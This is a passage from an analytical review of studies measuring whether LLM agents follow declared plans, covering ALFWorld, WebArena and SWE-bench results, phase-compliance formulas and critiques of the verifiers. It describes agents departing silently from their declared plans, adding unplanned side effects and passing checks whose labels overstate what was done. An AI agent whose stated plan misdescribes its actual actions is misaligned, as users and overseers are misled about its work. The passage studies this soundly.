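| 5. Go there and take the second pillow | 9. go to armchair 1; 10. take pillow 2 |
| 6. Go to the sofa and put the second pillow on it | 11. go to sofa 1; 12. move pillow 2 to sofa 1 |

All four scorable steps have matches in the right order, so the run keeps its structure. The four unmatched actions don't affect this result. They include an early visit to the sofa and an attempt, at action 4, to take the second pillow while still holding the first. A crude matcher might match step 5 to that attempt, which would make the agent appear to have worked out of order. The verifier avoids this error by searching for the best assignment of all the steps together.

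Action 8 is "move pillow 1 to sofa 1", which repeats action 7 in different words. The game probably didn't accept "put", so action 7 may have changed nothing. The verifier could still match step 3 to action 7, because it tests only whether the agent attempted the steps in order. If the agent had skipped action 8, the run could have passed with the first pillow still in the agent's hands.

### How often agents kept to the plan

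The table gives the percentage of Plan+ReAct runs that kept the declared structure, first overall and then by the number of steps in the plan.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Average steps | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 27.4 | 6.2 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 23.7 | 6.1 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
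| ALFWorld | Gemma | 21.5 | 7.6 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 44.6 | 4.8 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 36.1 | 4.8 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 28.2 | 5.7 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 25.4 | 4.6 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 23.5 | 4.8 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
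| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.1 | 5.6 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 67.9 | 5.1 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
| WebArena | Qwen | 42.2 | 6.7 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma | 61.4 | 5.6 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

Several of the cells for long plans rest on very few runs, including most of the zeros on ALFWorld.

The paper's text doesn't always match this table. The abstract reports that only 22–45% of runs kept the structure on three benchmarks (ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench), but the actual range is 12.1% to 44.6%. The abstract's figures fit only if Gemma's SWE-bench runs are left out.

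The text and the table give different figures for WebArena. In the text, WebArena plans are short, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, and agents kept 65.6% to 69.1% of them. In the table, the plans average 5.1 to 6.7 steps, about as long as elsewhere, and agents kept 42.2% to 67.9%. If the table is right, short plans can't explain why agents did better on WebArena. For plans of 6–7 steps, agents kept 39.7% to 64.1% on WebArena and 4.1% to 31.2% on the other benchmarks. The WebArena tasks may suit advance planning, or the benchmark's matching rules may be looser.

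On ALFWorld, agents kept 36.5% to 49.6% of plans with 4–5 steps but only 4.8% to 21.4% of those with 6–7. The verifier's all-or-nothing rule would produce a decline even if agents didn't lose track of long plans. If an agent follows each step with the same probability p, it keeps a plan of n steps with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.77, that gives about 31%, 18% and 10% for plans of 4–5, 6–7 and 8–10 steps, close to Qwen's 31.5%, 17.9% and 8.6% on Mind2Web. So Qwen seems to have followed the steps of long plans about as often as those of short ones. Gemma's decline on ALFWorld is much steeper. Long plans there probably belong to harder tasks, and some runs may have used up their 24 actions.

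Oota and colleagues say hierarchical plans are especially hard for a plain step-by-step loop to preserve. Where a model declared enough of them to measure, it kept 0.8% to 4.6% on ALFWorld, 14.5% to 22.6% on Mind2Web and 14.5% on SWE-bench. But these plans were also much longer than sequential ones, averaging 6 to 10 steps against 3 to 5. Qwen kept 17.3% of its hierarchical plans on Mind2Web, which averaged 6.6 steps, and 17.9% of all its plans with 6–7 steps. This comparison is rough because many of the same plans are in both groups, but it doesn't suggest that the tree shape makes a plan harder to follow than its length alone would. The verifier also checks only the smallest units of the tree, not whether "go to the countertop" and "take the peppershaker" together accomplish their parent, "acquire the peppershaker".

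Search plans did worst of all, but the rule hardly applies to them. A search plan might include two alternatives, such as looking for a tomato in the fridge or on the countertop. An agent that finds the tomato in one place has no reason to check the other, so it can't match all the steps.

The rule is also too strict for sequential plans, which made up most of DeepSeek's and Qwen's declarations on ALFWorld and Mind2Web. A sequential plan lets the agent change the remaining steps as it learns more, so an agent that did this would fail the verifier despite following its declaration. Predefined plans give clearer evidence because the agent has committed to a fixed list. DeepSeek and Qwen followed only 25.8% to 29.6% of their predefined plans on Mind2Web and SWE-bench, even though those plans averaged about four or five steps.

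### How far to trust the verifier

Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71, for a kappa of 0.35. The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other. Oota and colleagues conclude that the verifier disagrees with people about as much as people disagree with each other.

That is true, but the standard is low. A kappa of 0.35 with 71% agreement implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55 runs. A single verdict from the verifier or a person is therefore weak evidence. People presumably disagree about things like whether taking a mug from a different countertop still counts as the declared step.

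Averages over hundreds of runs can be sound even when single verdicts aren't, provided that the errors go in both directions, which kappa doesn't measure. If the verifier tends to overlook matches because the agent worded an action differently, all the percentages are too low, especially those for long plans. A verifier that missed one real match in twenty would fail about 19% of faithful four-step runs and 40% of faithful ten-step runs. The human check also covered only ALFWorld, and each benchmark has its own matching rules. The main finding, that many Plan+ReAct agents depart from their plans, probably holds despite these doubts because the rates are so low. The exact rates and the comparison of WebArena with the other benchmarks are much less certain.

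### Executors that follow the declared tree

For a hierarchical plan in Planning-as-Routing, the model acts as an orchestrator and splits the task into two to four subgoals in order of dependency. It labels each subgoal as a single action or as something to split further, up to three levels deep. The code then gives the smallest units, one at a time, to a worker, which is the same model with a different prompt. When the units under a subgoal are finished, the model writes a sentence or two about what the subgoal accomplished.

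Oota and colleagues didn't run the verifier on these runs. They count them as faithful by construction, because the code sends out the units in the declared order and records each one as it is sent. The record shows the order of the units but not whether the worker followed them, and some prompts let the worker depart from its unit. The ALFWorld prompt describes the unit as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and tells the worker to ignore it if the task needs something else. The workers for predefined and search plans, and those on SWE-bench, have similar instructions, but the sequential workers don't.

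This is a sensible instruction for an agent that has to get the task done. If the planner guessed that the mug was on the countertop but it was in a cupboard, a worker that followed the plan exactly would fail. But the instruction also means that the dispatch record can differ from what the worker did. In the invented travel booking, the code might dispatch "choose original payment method" and "confirm refund" under the subgoal "refund the card". A worker that found only one button on the page, for a travel credit, might click it. The dispatch record would still show both units in the right order under the right subgoal, even though the worker had chosen a travel credit instead of a refund.

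A worker may try to carry out its unit and still fail. The web agents that Aghzal and colleagues tested often failed on sound human-written subgoals, and detecting these failures required a separate test of each step's result.

Oota and colleagues do report their executors' plan adherence, as the share of declared units completed. The results for hierarchical plans, with the share of tasks solved, are:

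| Benchmark | Model | Units declared | Units completed | Adherence | Runs that completed every unit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 13.1 | 10.4 | 81% | 37.1% | 84.0% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 10.5 | 8.2 | 79% | 30.3% | 71.4% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 13.2 | 11.0 | 85% | 41.3% | 60.0% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 4.8 | 2.6 | 54% | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 5.2 | 2.7 | 50% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
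| Mind2Web | Gemma | 7.4 | 2.0 | 31% | 0.2% | 8.3% |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 13.7 | 2.0 | 16% | 0.5% | 44.2% |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 9.4 | 2.4 | 27% | 0.2% | 33.0% |

(The SWE-bench adherence figures come from a single seed.)

On SWE-bench, DeepSeek fixed 44.2% of the bugs while completing about two of the fourteen units it had declared. Agents solved the most SWE-bench tasks with the hierarchical plan, out of four kinds, but that plan would have been a very poor explanation of the work because most of the steps in its tree never happened. Oota and colleagues attribute the incomplete plans to their size and the limit on actions. Some units were probably also unnecessary once the agent had found the bug.

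Predefined plans did a little better, with 86% to 93% adherence on ALFWorld, 33% to 56% on Mind2Web and about 30% on SWE-bench. Sequential plans scored 100% on ALFWorld and SWE-bench, but the number of planned units equals the number completed in every row for those two benchmarks. The executor can drop or rewrite any step it hasn't reached, so the score seems to follow from how the units were counted.

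These figures make it hard to say how much enforcement narrows the gap between plan and actions. On ALFWorld, 30% to 41% of enforced hierarchical runs completed the whole tree, while unenforced agents kept the structure of at most 11.4% of such plans. On Mind2Web, at most 1.9% of enforced runs completed the whole tree, while unenforced agents kept the structure of 14.5% to 22.6% of plans. Neither comparison is exact, because both the measures and the plans differ. Running the verifier on the enforced runs as well would have helped.

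### Success rates and the extra attempts given to search

The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved. "Model's choice" is Planning-as-Routing using the kind of plan the model named. For the hierarchical and search columns, the researchers forced one kind of plan on every task.

| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan+ReAct | Hierarchical | Search | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
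| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0 | 48.0 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 72.1 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 53.5 | 54.0 | 71.4 | 79.6 | 66.7 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 11.2 | 15.3 | 60.0 | 49.5 | 56.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 5.1 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 38.4 | 36.0 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.5 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 17.9 | 22.3 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
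| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.7 | 12.6 | 29.0 | 21.1 | 25.7 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5 | 47.2 | 53.7 | 58.0 | 46.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen | 33.2 | 33.8 | 39.5 | 57.7 | 40.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma | 31.8 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 30.6 | 43.2 |

Writing a plan and leaving it in view made little difference. It raised success in six of the twelve rows and lowered it in the other six, mostly by a few points or less. Such a plan may still reassure the user.

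In the abstract's main comparison, DeepSeek rises from 0.48 with Plan+ReAct to 0.92 with search on ALFWorld. Search has an advantage there because it tries an average of 3.35 plans per task, each in a freshly reset environment. To allow for this, Oota and colleagues ran the no-plan agents three times on each task and let the same kind of judge pick the best attempt. On ALFWorld this raised DeepSeek to 52.6% and Qwen to 66.4%, still well below search. On WebArena, search led by 12.8 and 19.1 points for the two models, although it had nearly four attempts per task and the control had three. On SWE-bench, the repeated no-plan runs did slightly better than search. The main text reports that search led by 11.7 to 38.1 points on ALFWorld and 15.3 to 23.3 on WebArena, while the figures in the appendix table give 13.2 to 39.2 and 12.8 to 19.1, but search leads on both benchmarks either way.

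An agent booking real travel can't cancel and retry to see which of four attempts goes best. The hierarchical executor is a fairer test of enforcement because it makes one attempt per task within the same limit on actions. It beat Plan+ReAct in eleven of the twelve rows. DeepSeek solved 84.0% of the ALFWorld tasks with the hierarchical executor, compared with 60.0% that it solved in at least one of three runs without a plan. The hierarchical executor uses more model calls and more text than the plain loop, but the evidence that enforcing a structure helps the agent is reasonably good, and stronger than the evidence that the declared steps describe what the agent did.

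Plan ratings barely predicted whether tasks succeeded. A judge model rated plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the execution, and the correlation between a plan's rating and the success of its task never exceeded 0.18 in absolute value. DeepSeek's Plan+ReAct plans on ALFWorld averaged 2.84, as high as any group in that comparison, but only 48% of the tasks succeeded. The model's choice of plan type wasn't informative either. When Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, success hardly changed. They also write that the model's choice trailed the best fixed type for every pair of benchmark and model, but Gemma on WebArena is an exception, with 43.2% for its own choices against 37.8% for the best fixed type.

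### Skipped, reordered, added and revised steps

The verifier gives the same verdict to departures that a user would judge very differently. In the booking example, the agent might skip the check that the booking is refundable. It might cancel first and check afterwards, when it may be too late to avoid losing the money. It might add an unplanned action, such as signing the user up for marketing emails. Or it might write, "The site offers only a travel credit, so I will phone the company instead", and then follow the new plan.

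Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured some of these separately in their sessions of real coding work. They reduced plans and logs to sequences of six types of action, such as READ, WRITE and EXECUTE, and defined the divergence between a plan P and a log L as

Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|,

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of types that appears in both in the same order. If the plan is READ, WRITE, EXECUTE and the agent reads, runs a command and then writes, the longest common sequence has two items, so divergence is 1/3, even though the agent skipped nothing.

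Across 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, divergence averaged 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Plans did not mention 87% of the actions agents executed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich warn against reading this as improvisation, since the logs are much longer than the plans. The method is also coarse enough that any later file edit can count as the planned one, which hides some departures. In a hand-checked sample, about a fifth of the steps listed by the model that extracted the plans weren't stated in the agent's text.

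*Plan adherence* can also mean different things under different scoring rules. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs a judge model to give the lowest score when an agent omits several steps, does them out of order or replaces them with unplanned actions. A missing step counts as a failure even if the result was no worse. Oota and colleagues adapted this rubric to score how many steps the agent completed, and added a rule that if the executor explicitly changes the rest of its plan, the judge should use the new version.

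| Departure | Oota's structure verifier | Oota's adherence rubric | GPA rubric | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | Run fails | Lowers the score | Lowers the score | Rises |
| Steps out of order | Run fails | No stated penalty | Lowers the score | Rises |
| Added action | Allowed | No penalty unless it displaces a step | Lowers the score if it replaces a step | Unchanged |
| Openly revised plan | Run fails if an original step is missing | Judge uses the new plan | Judge assesses the replanning separately | Rises if old steps remain undone |

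None of these measures penalizes an action just for being outside the plan, so a run can score perfectly and still have unplanned side effects. An agent that followed the plan "cancel the booking, refund the card" but also ticked the marketing opt-in box would pass them all.

User complaints suggest that unannounced departures from a plan bother people more than rigidity does. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies reports of delegation gone wrong, including posts from Reddit. In 11.5% of them, the agent deviated from an expected course, such as a plan it had made with the user. In only 0.5%, it failed to adapt when circumstances changed. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often either problem occurs. Users also notice a broken agreement more easily than a missed chance to adapt.

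Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no sign that departures led to worse work. Sessions with high divergence were no more likely than others to end with the developer changing or removing the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 1.35). The interval rules out a large effect, at least for this outcome. Coding is a favorable case, though, because the developer can undo the changes and inspect them in a diff, which would not exist for an action like cancelling a hotel reservation.

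Sticking to a plan can also be a mistake. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plan to Action* that a poor plan hurt coding agents more than having no plan. An agent that finds its plan won't work should therefore change it, but it has to decide how much to change and whether to tell the user. Aghzal and colleagues recommend letting an executor signal that the page isn't what the planner expected and ask for clarification or a new plan, instead of having to click something.

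*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) treats the amount of change as a matter of cost. Suppose a disruption makes some of the remaining actions impossible, and V is the value of finishing the best plan still available. Writing a new plan achieves V but costs c_P in computation and moves the agent a distance D_P from the old plan. Repairing the old plan costs c_R, moves it a shorter distance D_R and may yield a result worse by Δ. The model also sets a price, σ, on each unit of distance from the old plan, partly because people may have approved that plan. On these terms, a new plan is better than a repair when

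Δ + c_R − c_P > σ(D_P − D_R).

In an earlier study that the paper cites, replanning a trip changed six to nine slots in the itinerary, while repairing it changed one or two. If the agent gives no weight to how far the new itinerary is from the old one, it will make the larger change for any small gain. If that weight, σ, is high, it will accept a somewhat worse itinerary that the user still recognizes.

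The paper treats σ as a policy setting, so someone has to choose it. A single penalty per unit of distance is probably too crude for a plan that a user has approved. In the booking example, the user would hardly care if the agent swapped two clicks on the refund page but would care a lot if it replaced the card refund with a credit, even though either change might alter just one step.

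## Whether coding agents follow the phases they are given

Before they could look for a free-form step in the log, Oota and colleagues had to decide what it meant. Coding agents offer an easier case, because many scaffolds give the model the same short plan for every bug. The plan in SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing reported bugs, comes down to four phases:

- *Navigate*: search for, open and read files related to the bug report.
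- *Reproduce*: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
- *Patch*: edit the application's code.
- *Validate*: run the reproduction test and write further tests to check the fix.

The model reads this plan in its instructions, but nothing in the scaffold makes it comply. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues measured how closely models follow the plan in *From Plan to Action*. They ran SWE-agent with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small coding model from Mistral. Each model tried the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified under eight versions of the plan, for 16,000 runs. Repeated runs and a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, bring the total to 21,120. None of these models is at the frontier in late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

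### Computing phases from actions

The phase labels come from the agent's actions and not from anything it writes about them. The method builds on a tool from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, turn a trajectory into a graph of distinct actions and give each one a phase: localization, patching, validation or "general". Some tools belong to a single phase. For the others, these rules decide:

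| Action | Before any patch | After a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Create or edit a test file | Localization | Validation |
| Create or edit any other file | Patching | Patching |
| Search or read a test file | Localization | Validation |
| Search or read any other file | Localization | Localization |
| Run Python or pytest | Localization | Validation |

Any action that no rule covers is labeled "general". The later study uses a finer set of labels, which separates navigation from reproduction and new tests from a project's existing tests.

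The labelling rules use only the command, the type of file and whether a patch came earlier. They don't use the agent's reasons or the action's result, even though the graph stores whether each action succeeded.

Like a refinement mapping, this method builds the description from the low-level steps, but its rules also depend on what came before. One of the study's example runs has nine steps, which become N R R P V V V P V. The agent opened the buggy file (N), wrote and ran a test (R R), and edited the file (P). It then spent three steps writing and running a more comprehensive test (V V V), edited the file again to handle corner cases (P), and ran the test once more (V).

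### Four scores

Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, m their number, and S the set of phases that appear in the run. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues define three scores and combine them:

- *Phase compliance* is the share of planned phases that appear at all: PPC = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|.
- *Order compliance* is POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m. Here iₖ is the position at which the k-th planned phase first appears, and LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence of those positions.
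- *Phase fidelity* falls when the run contains phases that the plan doesn't: PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|.
- *Plan compliance* is their geometric mean: PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3).

In one example, the agent writes and rewrites a reproduction script (steps 1–4) before reading the code (steps 5–7). It patches at step 8 and validates at step 10. The first positions of navigate, reproduce, patch and validate are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases appear and no others do, so the other two scores are 1 and the overall score is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

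Another agent navigates (steps 1–3), patches (step 4) and submits. Two of the four phases appear, so phase compliance is 2/4. They start in the right order, at steps 1 and 4, but the formula still divides by four, so order compliance is also 2/4. Fidelity is 1. The overall score is (0.5 · 0.5 · 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. Neither agent's patch resolved its bug.

A skipped phase is penalized twice, once as missing and once as out of order. Skipping one phase of four lowers the overall score to 0.83, compared with 0.91 for swapping two neighbouring phases and 0.93 for adding a phase.

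The formulas also use only the first appearance of each phase. If an agent edits the code again after its last test and submits the untested version (N R P V P), the run still scores 1 on every measure. The nine-step run above would have kept its perfect score if the agent had stopped after the second edit.

### Results under the standard plan

The table gives average scores on SWE-bench Verified, separately for runs that fixed the bug and runs that didn't.

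| Model | Runs | Phase | Order | Fidelity | Overall | Bugs resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Resolved | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 56.3% |
| | Unresolved | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.77 | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Resolved | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 38.4% |
| | Unresolved | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.81 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Resolved | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 39.4% |
| | Unresolved | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.72 | |
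| Devstral-small | Resolved | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 64.8% |
| | Unresolved | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | |

Devstral-small carried out nearly every phase in order. Its fidelity of 0.80 is what the formula gives for one phase outside the plan (4/5), and that extra phase was mostly running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often did the same. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues consider this good practice and conclude that the plan is incomplete, so the fidelity score penalizes both models for useful work.

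GPT-5 mini's phase and order scores are equal, so it followed the planned order in the phases it carried out. It lost its points by skipping phases, usually reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 almost never added phases that weren't in the plan but tended to omit some that were. Both DeepSeek models sometimes wrote a reproduction test before reading the code.

These differences are a poor measure of the amount of work in the phases. The same four words can describe either model's graphs, although Devstral-small's average 86 distinct actions and 179 transitions between them, and DeepSeek-V3's average 15 and 27.

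Resolved runs had higher compliance scores than unresolved ones for three of the four models. The difference was small but statistically significant for Devstral-small (0.92 against 0.90, p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.76 against 0.72, p = 0.032), and not significant for DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, unresolved runs scored higher, but not significantly (p = 0.285). These differences don't show that compliance helped, since a confusing bug could make an agent both depart from the plan and fail.

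Difficulty further complicates these results. The next table gives the overall score by difficulty, with resolved runs before the slash and unresolved runs after it.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Devstral-small | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.92 |

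Liu, Dehghan and colleagues explain GPT-5 mini's odd result by saying that it skips reproduction on easy bugs, where the bug report already points to the fault, and follows the plan more closely on harder ones. That fits the bugs it fixed, but among those it failed to fix, compliance fell steadily with difficulty, from 0.81 to 0.68. The sample of hard bugs is also small. According to the breakdown in Oota and colleagues, only 45 of the 500 bugs have an estimated repair time of more than an hour, so if "hard" means those, each compliance figure for hard bugs comes from a few dozen runs at most.

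### Without a plan

In a test of whether the plan changes anything, the agents received no plan, only the bug report and an instruction to satisfy it. Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated, with some other phases in between. GPT-5 mini followed part of the same workflow, often without reproducing the bug. The two DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched.

So a high compliance score doesn't show that an agent was following its instructions. Devstral-small seems to have learned the workflow in training and would have produced much the same sequence without being told. The cause of the compliance may not matter to a user who reads the plan as a description of the work, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to steer the agent by editing the plan.

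All four models resolved fewer bugs without the plan. The drop was minor for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini but substantial for the two DeepSeek models, especially R1. These two had skipped much of the plan when they had it, so a plan can evidently help an agent that doesn't follow it closely.

Each model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Many of these differences are due to chance. When the researchers ran the standard plan three times, DeepSeek-R1 got a different outcome at least once on 213 of the 500 bugs, and GPT-5 mini on 99. Counting only bugs with stable outcomes reduces the totals to 4, 16, 4 and 7, respectively.

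In the remaining cases that the researchers inspected by hand, the plan did harm. Following its instruction to reproduce the bug, the model wrote a faulty test and then kept patching the code to pass it. Without that instruction, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues suspect that the model had seen some of these fixes in training.

### Altered plans and reminders

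The other settings removed, added or moved phases, or repeated the standard plan every five steps. The table gives the overall scores for three of them beside the standard plan's, again as resolved / unresolved.

| Model | Standard | No reproduction | No validation | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
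| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.71 / 0.42 |
| Devstral-small | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

Scores in different columns aren't directly comparable, because each run is measured against the plan it received. GPT-5 mini scores higher for following the plan when the plan omits reproduction, partly because it often skipped that phase anyway.

Devstral-small kept reproducing bugs when the plan left out that phase, and its fidelity fell to between 0.53 and 0.56. Still, both it and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently under a plan that left out only this phase than under no plan, and both resolved notably fewer bugs. Listing only three phases seems to discourage agents from carrying out a fourth. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, apparently because it relies on testing to find and fix wrong patches.

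The finding that a poor plan hurts agents more than no plan rests on these settings, but DeepSeek-R1 contributes little to it because many of its runs broke down too early to provide much evidence about compliance. In 349 of its runs without the reproduction phase, it wrote its tool calls as plain text, which the scaffold couldn't execute, and the runs ended after repeated errors. It had the same problem in 413 runs where the only addition to the plan was a final step for summarizing the changes.

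An agent that does almost nothing can still earn a perfect fidelity score, because it does nothing outside the plan. DeepSeek-R1's unresolved runs without the validation phase averaged 0.20 for phase compliance, 0.19 for order and 1.00 for fidelity. The published overall average of 0.46 is too high for those components, since an average of geometric means can't exceed the geometric mean of the averages, which here is 0.34. The overall average may leave out runs with no phases at all.

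Adding a summary step hardly affected the other three models. Adding runs of the project's existing tests at the start and end changed little for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which ran them anyway, but DeepSeek-V3 did worse. The long output of the early tests seems to have led it to fix the test environment instead of the bug.

One plan told agents to navigate, patch, reproduce and then validate, which put the patch before the reproduction test. Devstral-small still wrote the test first. Its usual order is navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, which keeps at most three of the four phases in the planned sequence. Its order compliance should therefore be 3/4, and its published average for resolved runs is 0.75. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch, as instructed, and fixed 196 bugs instead of 191. On bugs with stable outcomes, the gain disappeared (38.3% against 38%).

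The labels may distort the scores in this setting. The 2025 rules count any test that an agent writes after a patch as validation. An agent that followed the new order exactly would therefore never receive the reproduction label, and its phase compliance could not exceed 3/4. The scores are fair only if the later study changed that rule.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues report that reminding agents of the plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models. They say that compliance improved for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed similar for the others. Their table agrees except for DeepSeek-R1, whose compliance in unresolved runs fell from 0.72 to 0.42. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small resolved more bugs with nearly unchanged compliance, so the reminders must have helped in some way that these scores don't measure. The researchers observed that reminders kept agents from drifting into irrelevant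 directories. Phase labels wouldn't show this, because reading the wrong file still counts as navigation.

### The drop on SWE-bench Pro

On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder bugs that are less likely to be in a model's training data, plan compliance fell by an average of 13%. The comparison uses only 31 bugs, chosen because at least one of the models had resolved each under the standard plan. This leaves out the hardest bugs, so the drop might well be larger on the full benchmark.

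In many runs, the agent went back and forth between navigating and patching and never reached validation. Agents also gave up early on writing reproduction tests and checked their patches with the project's existing tests instead. That substitution lowers the scores twice, because it counts as both a missing validation phase and an extra phase from outside the plan. An agent that navigated, patched and ran the existing tests would score 0.5 for phases, 0.5 for order and 0.8 for fidelity, or about 0.58 overall, though most developers would say it had skipped one phase, the reproduction.

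Liu, Dehghan and colleagues attribute the drop to difficulty and to less contamination. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't separate their effects. If contamination matters, some of the compliance on SWE-bench Verified came from models repeating a workflow they had seen succeed on the same bugs.

### Why people agree about phases

Agreement on the phase labels was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.99 on 320 actions. With four labels, that means roughly two or three disagreements. Two people reached a kappa of only 0.35 when they judged whether runs had followed their free-form plans, and the raters in *STAGE* reached 0.52 on a robot's first subgoal.

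An annotator of phases picks a label for one action from a short fixed list, and the facts needed to choose (the command, the file, whether a patch came earlier) are in the log. But an annotator of a free-form plan has to decide what "find the second mug" requires, whether a detour satisfies it, and then whether the entire run satisfied it.

Much of the disagreement about phases had also been settled beforehand. For the 2025 tool, two of the researchers and GPT-5 independently assigned phases to each tool and command. All three identified some that could belong to several phases. For example, `cat` can be used to read a file, either to find the bug or to choose tests for the fix, but it can also overwrite a file. Where the assignments differed, the two researchers met, considered GPT-5's reasoning and agreed on an answer. They developed the rules in the first table through those discussions.

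A kappa of 0.99 therefore shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but not that a label such as "validate" means what a user would take it to mean.

### What "validate" means

In a hypothetical case, a user reports that a program crashes on 29 February. The agent takes four steps, and each label accurately describes its step.

| Action | Label | What a user might infer | What happened |
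|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the date parser | Navigate | The agent found the fault | It opened the right file and misread it |
| Writes and runs a new test | Reproduce | The test triggers the crash | The test fails because of a mistyped import |
| Edits the date parser | Patch | The crash is fixed | The edit changes an unrelated branch |
| Runs the test again | Validate | The fix works | The test fails on the same import |

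The run scores 1 on all four measures. "Validate" is correct because the study applies that label whenever an agent wrote or ran a new test after patching, even if the test failed or had nothing to do with the crash. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues found faulty reproduction tests by hand, so the second row is plausible.

The 2025 rules are looser still, because reading a test file after a patch counts as validation. Also, if an agent adds a print statement to the application to find a bug, the edit counts as a patch because the file isn't a test. Every test the agent runs after that counts as validation, even though it hasn't tried to fix anything yet.

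In other cases, the label is too strict. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe two runs that fixed the same bug with nearly the same patch. The agent using Devstral-small ran its test after the edit. The agent using DeepSeek-V3 edited the file once, thought through some edge cases and submitted. The graph contains actions but not reasoning, so the DeepSeek-V3 run has no validation phase. That agent did check less, but the missing phase doesn't mean its patch was bad.

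A user who sees a tick beside "validate" can safely conclude that the agent did some testing. To learn more, the user needs to see the test and its output.

### Fixed and free-form vocabularies

Labelling a run with fixed phases takes little compute and can be done while the run is still going. Liu, Chen and colleagues analysed 4,000 trajectories in under four minutes. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) instead developed its labels by reading 40 trajectories from each of three agents, about 14,000 pairs of thoughts, actions and results. This slower method can check whether an action faithfully carries out the thought just before it, which the phase rules can't.

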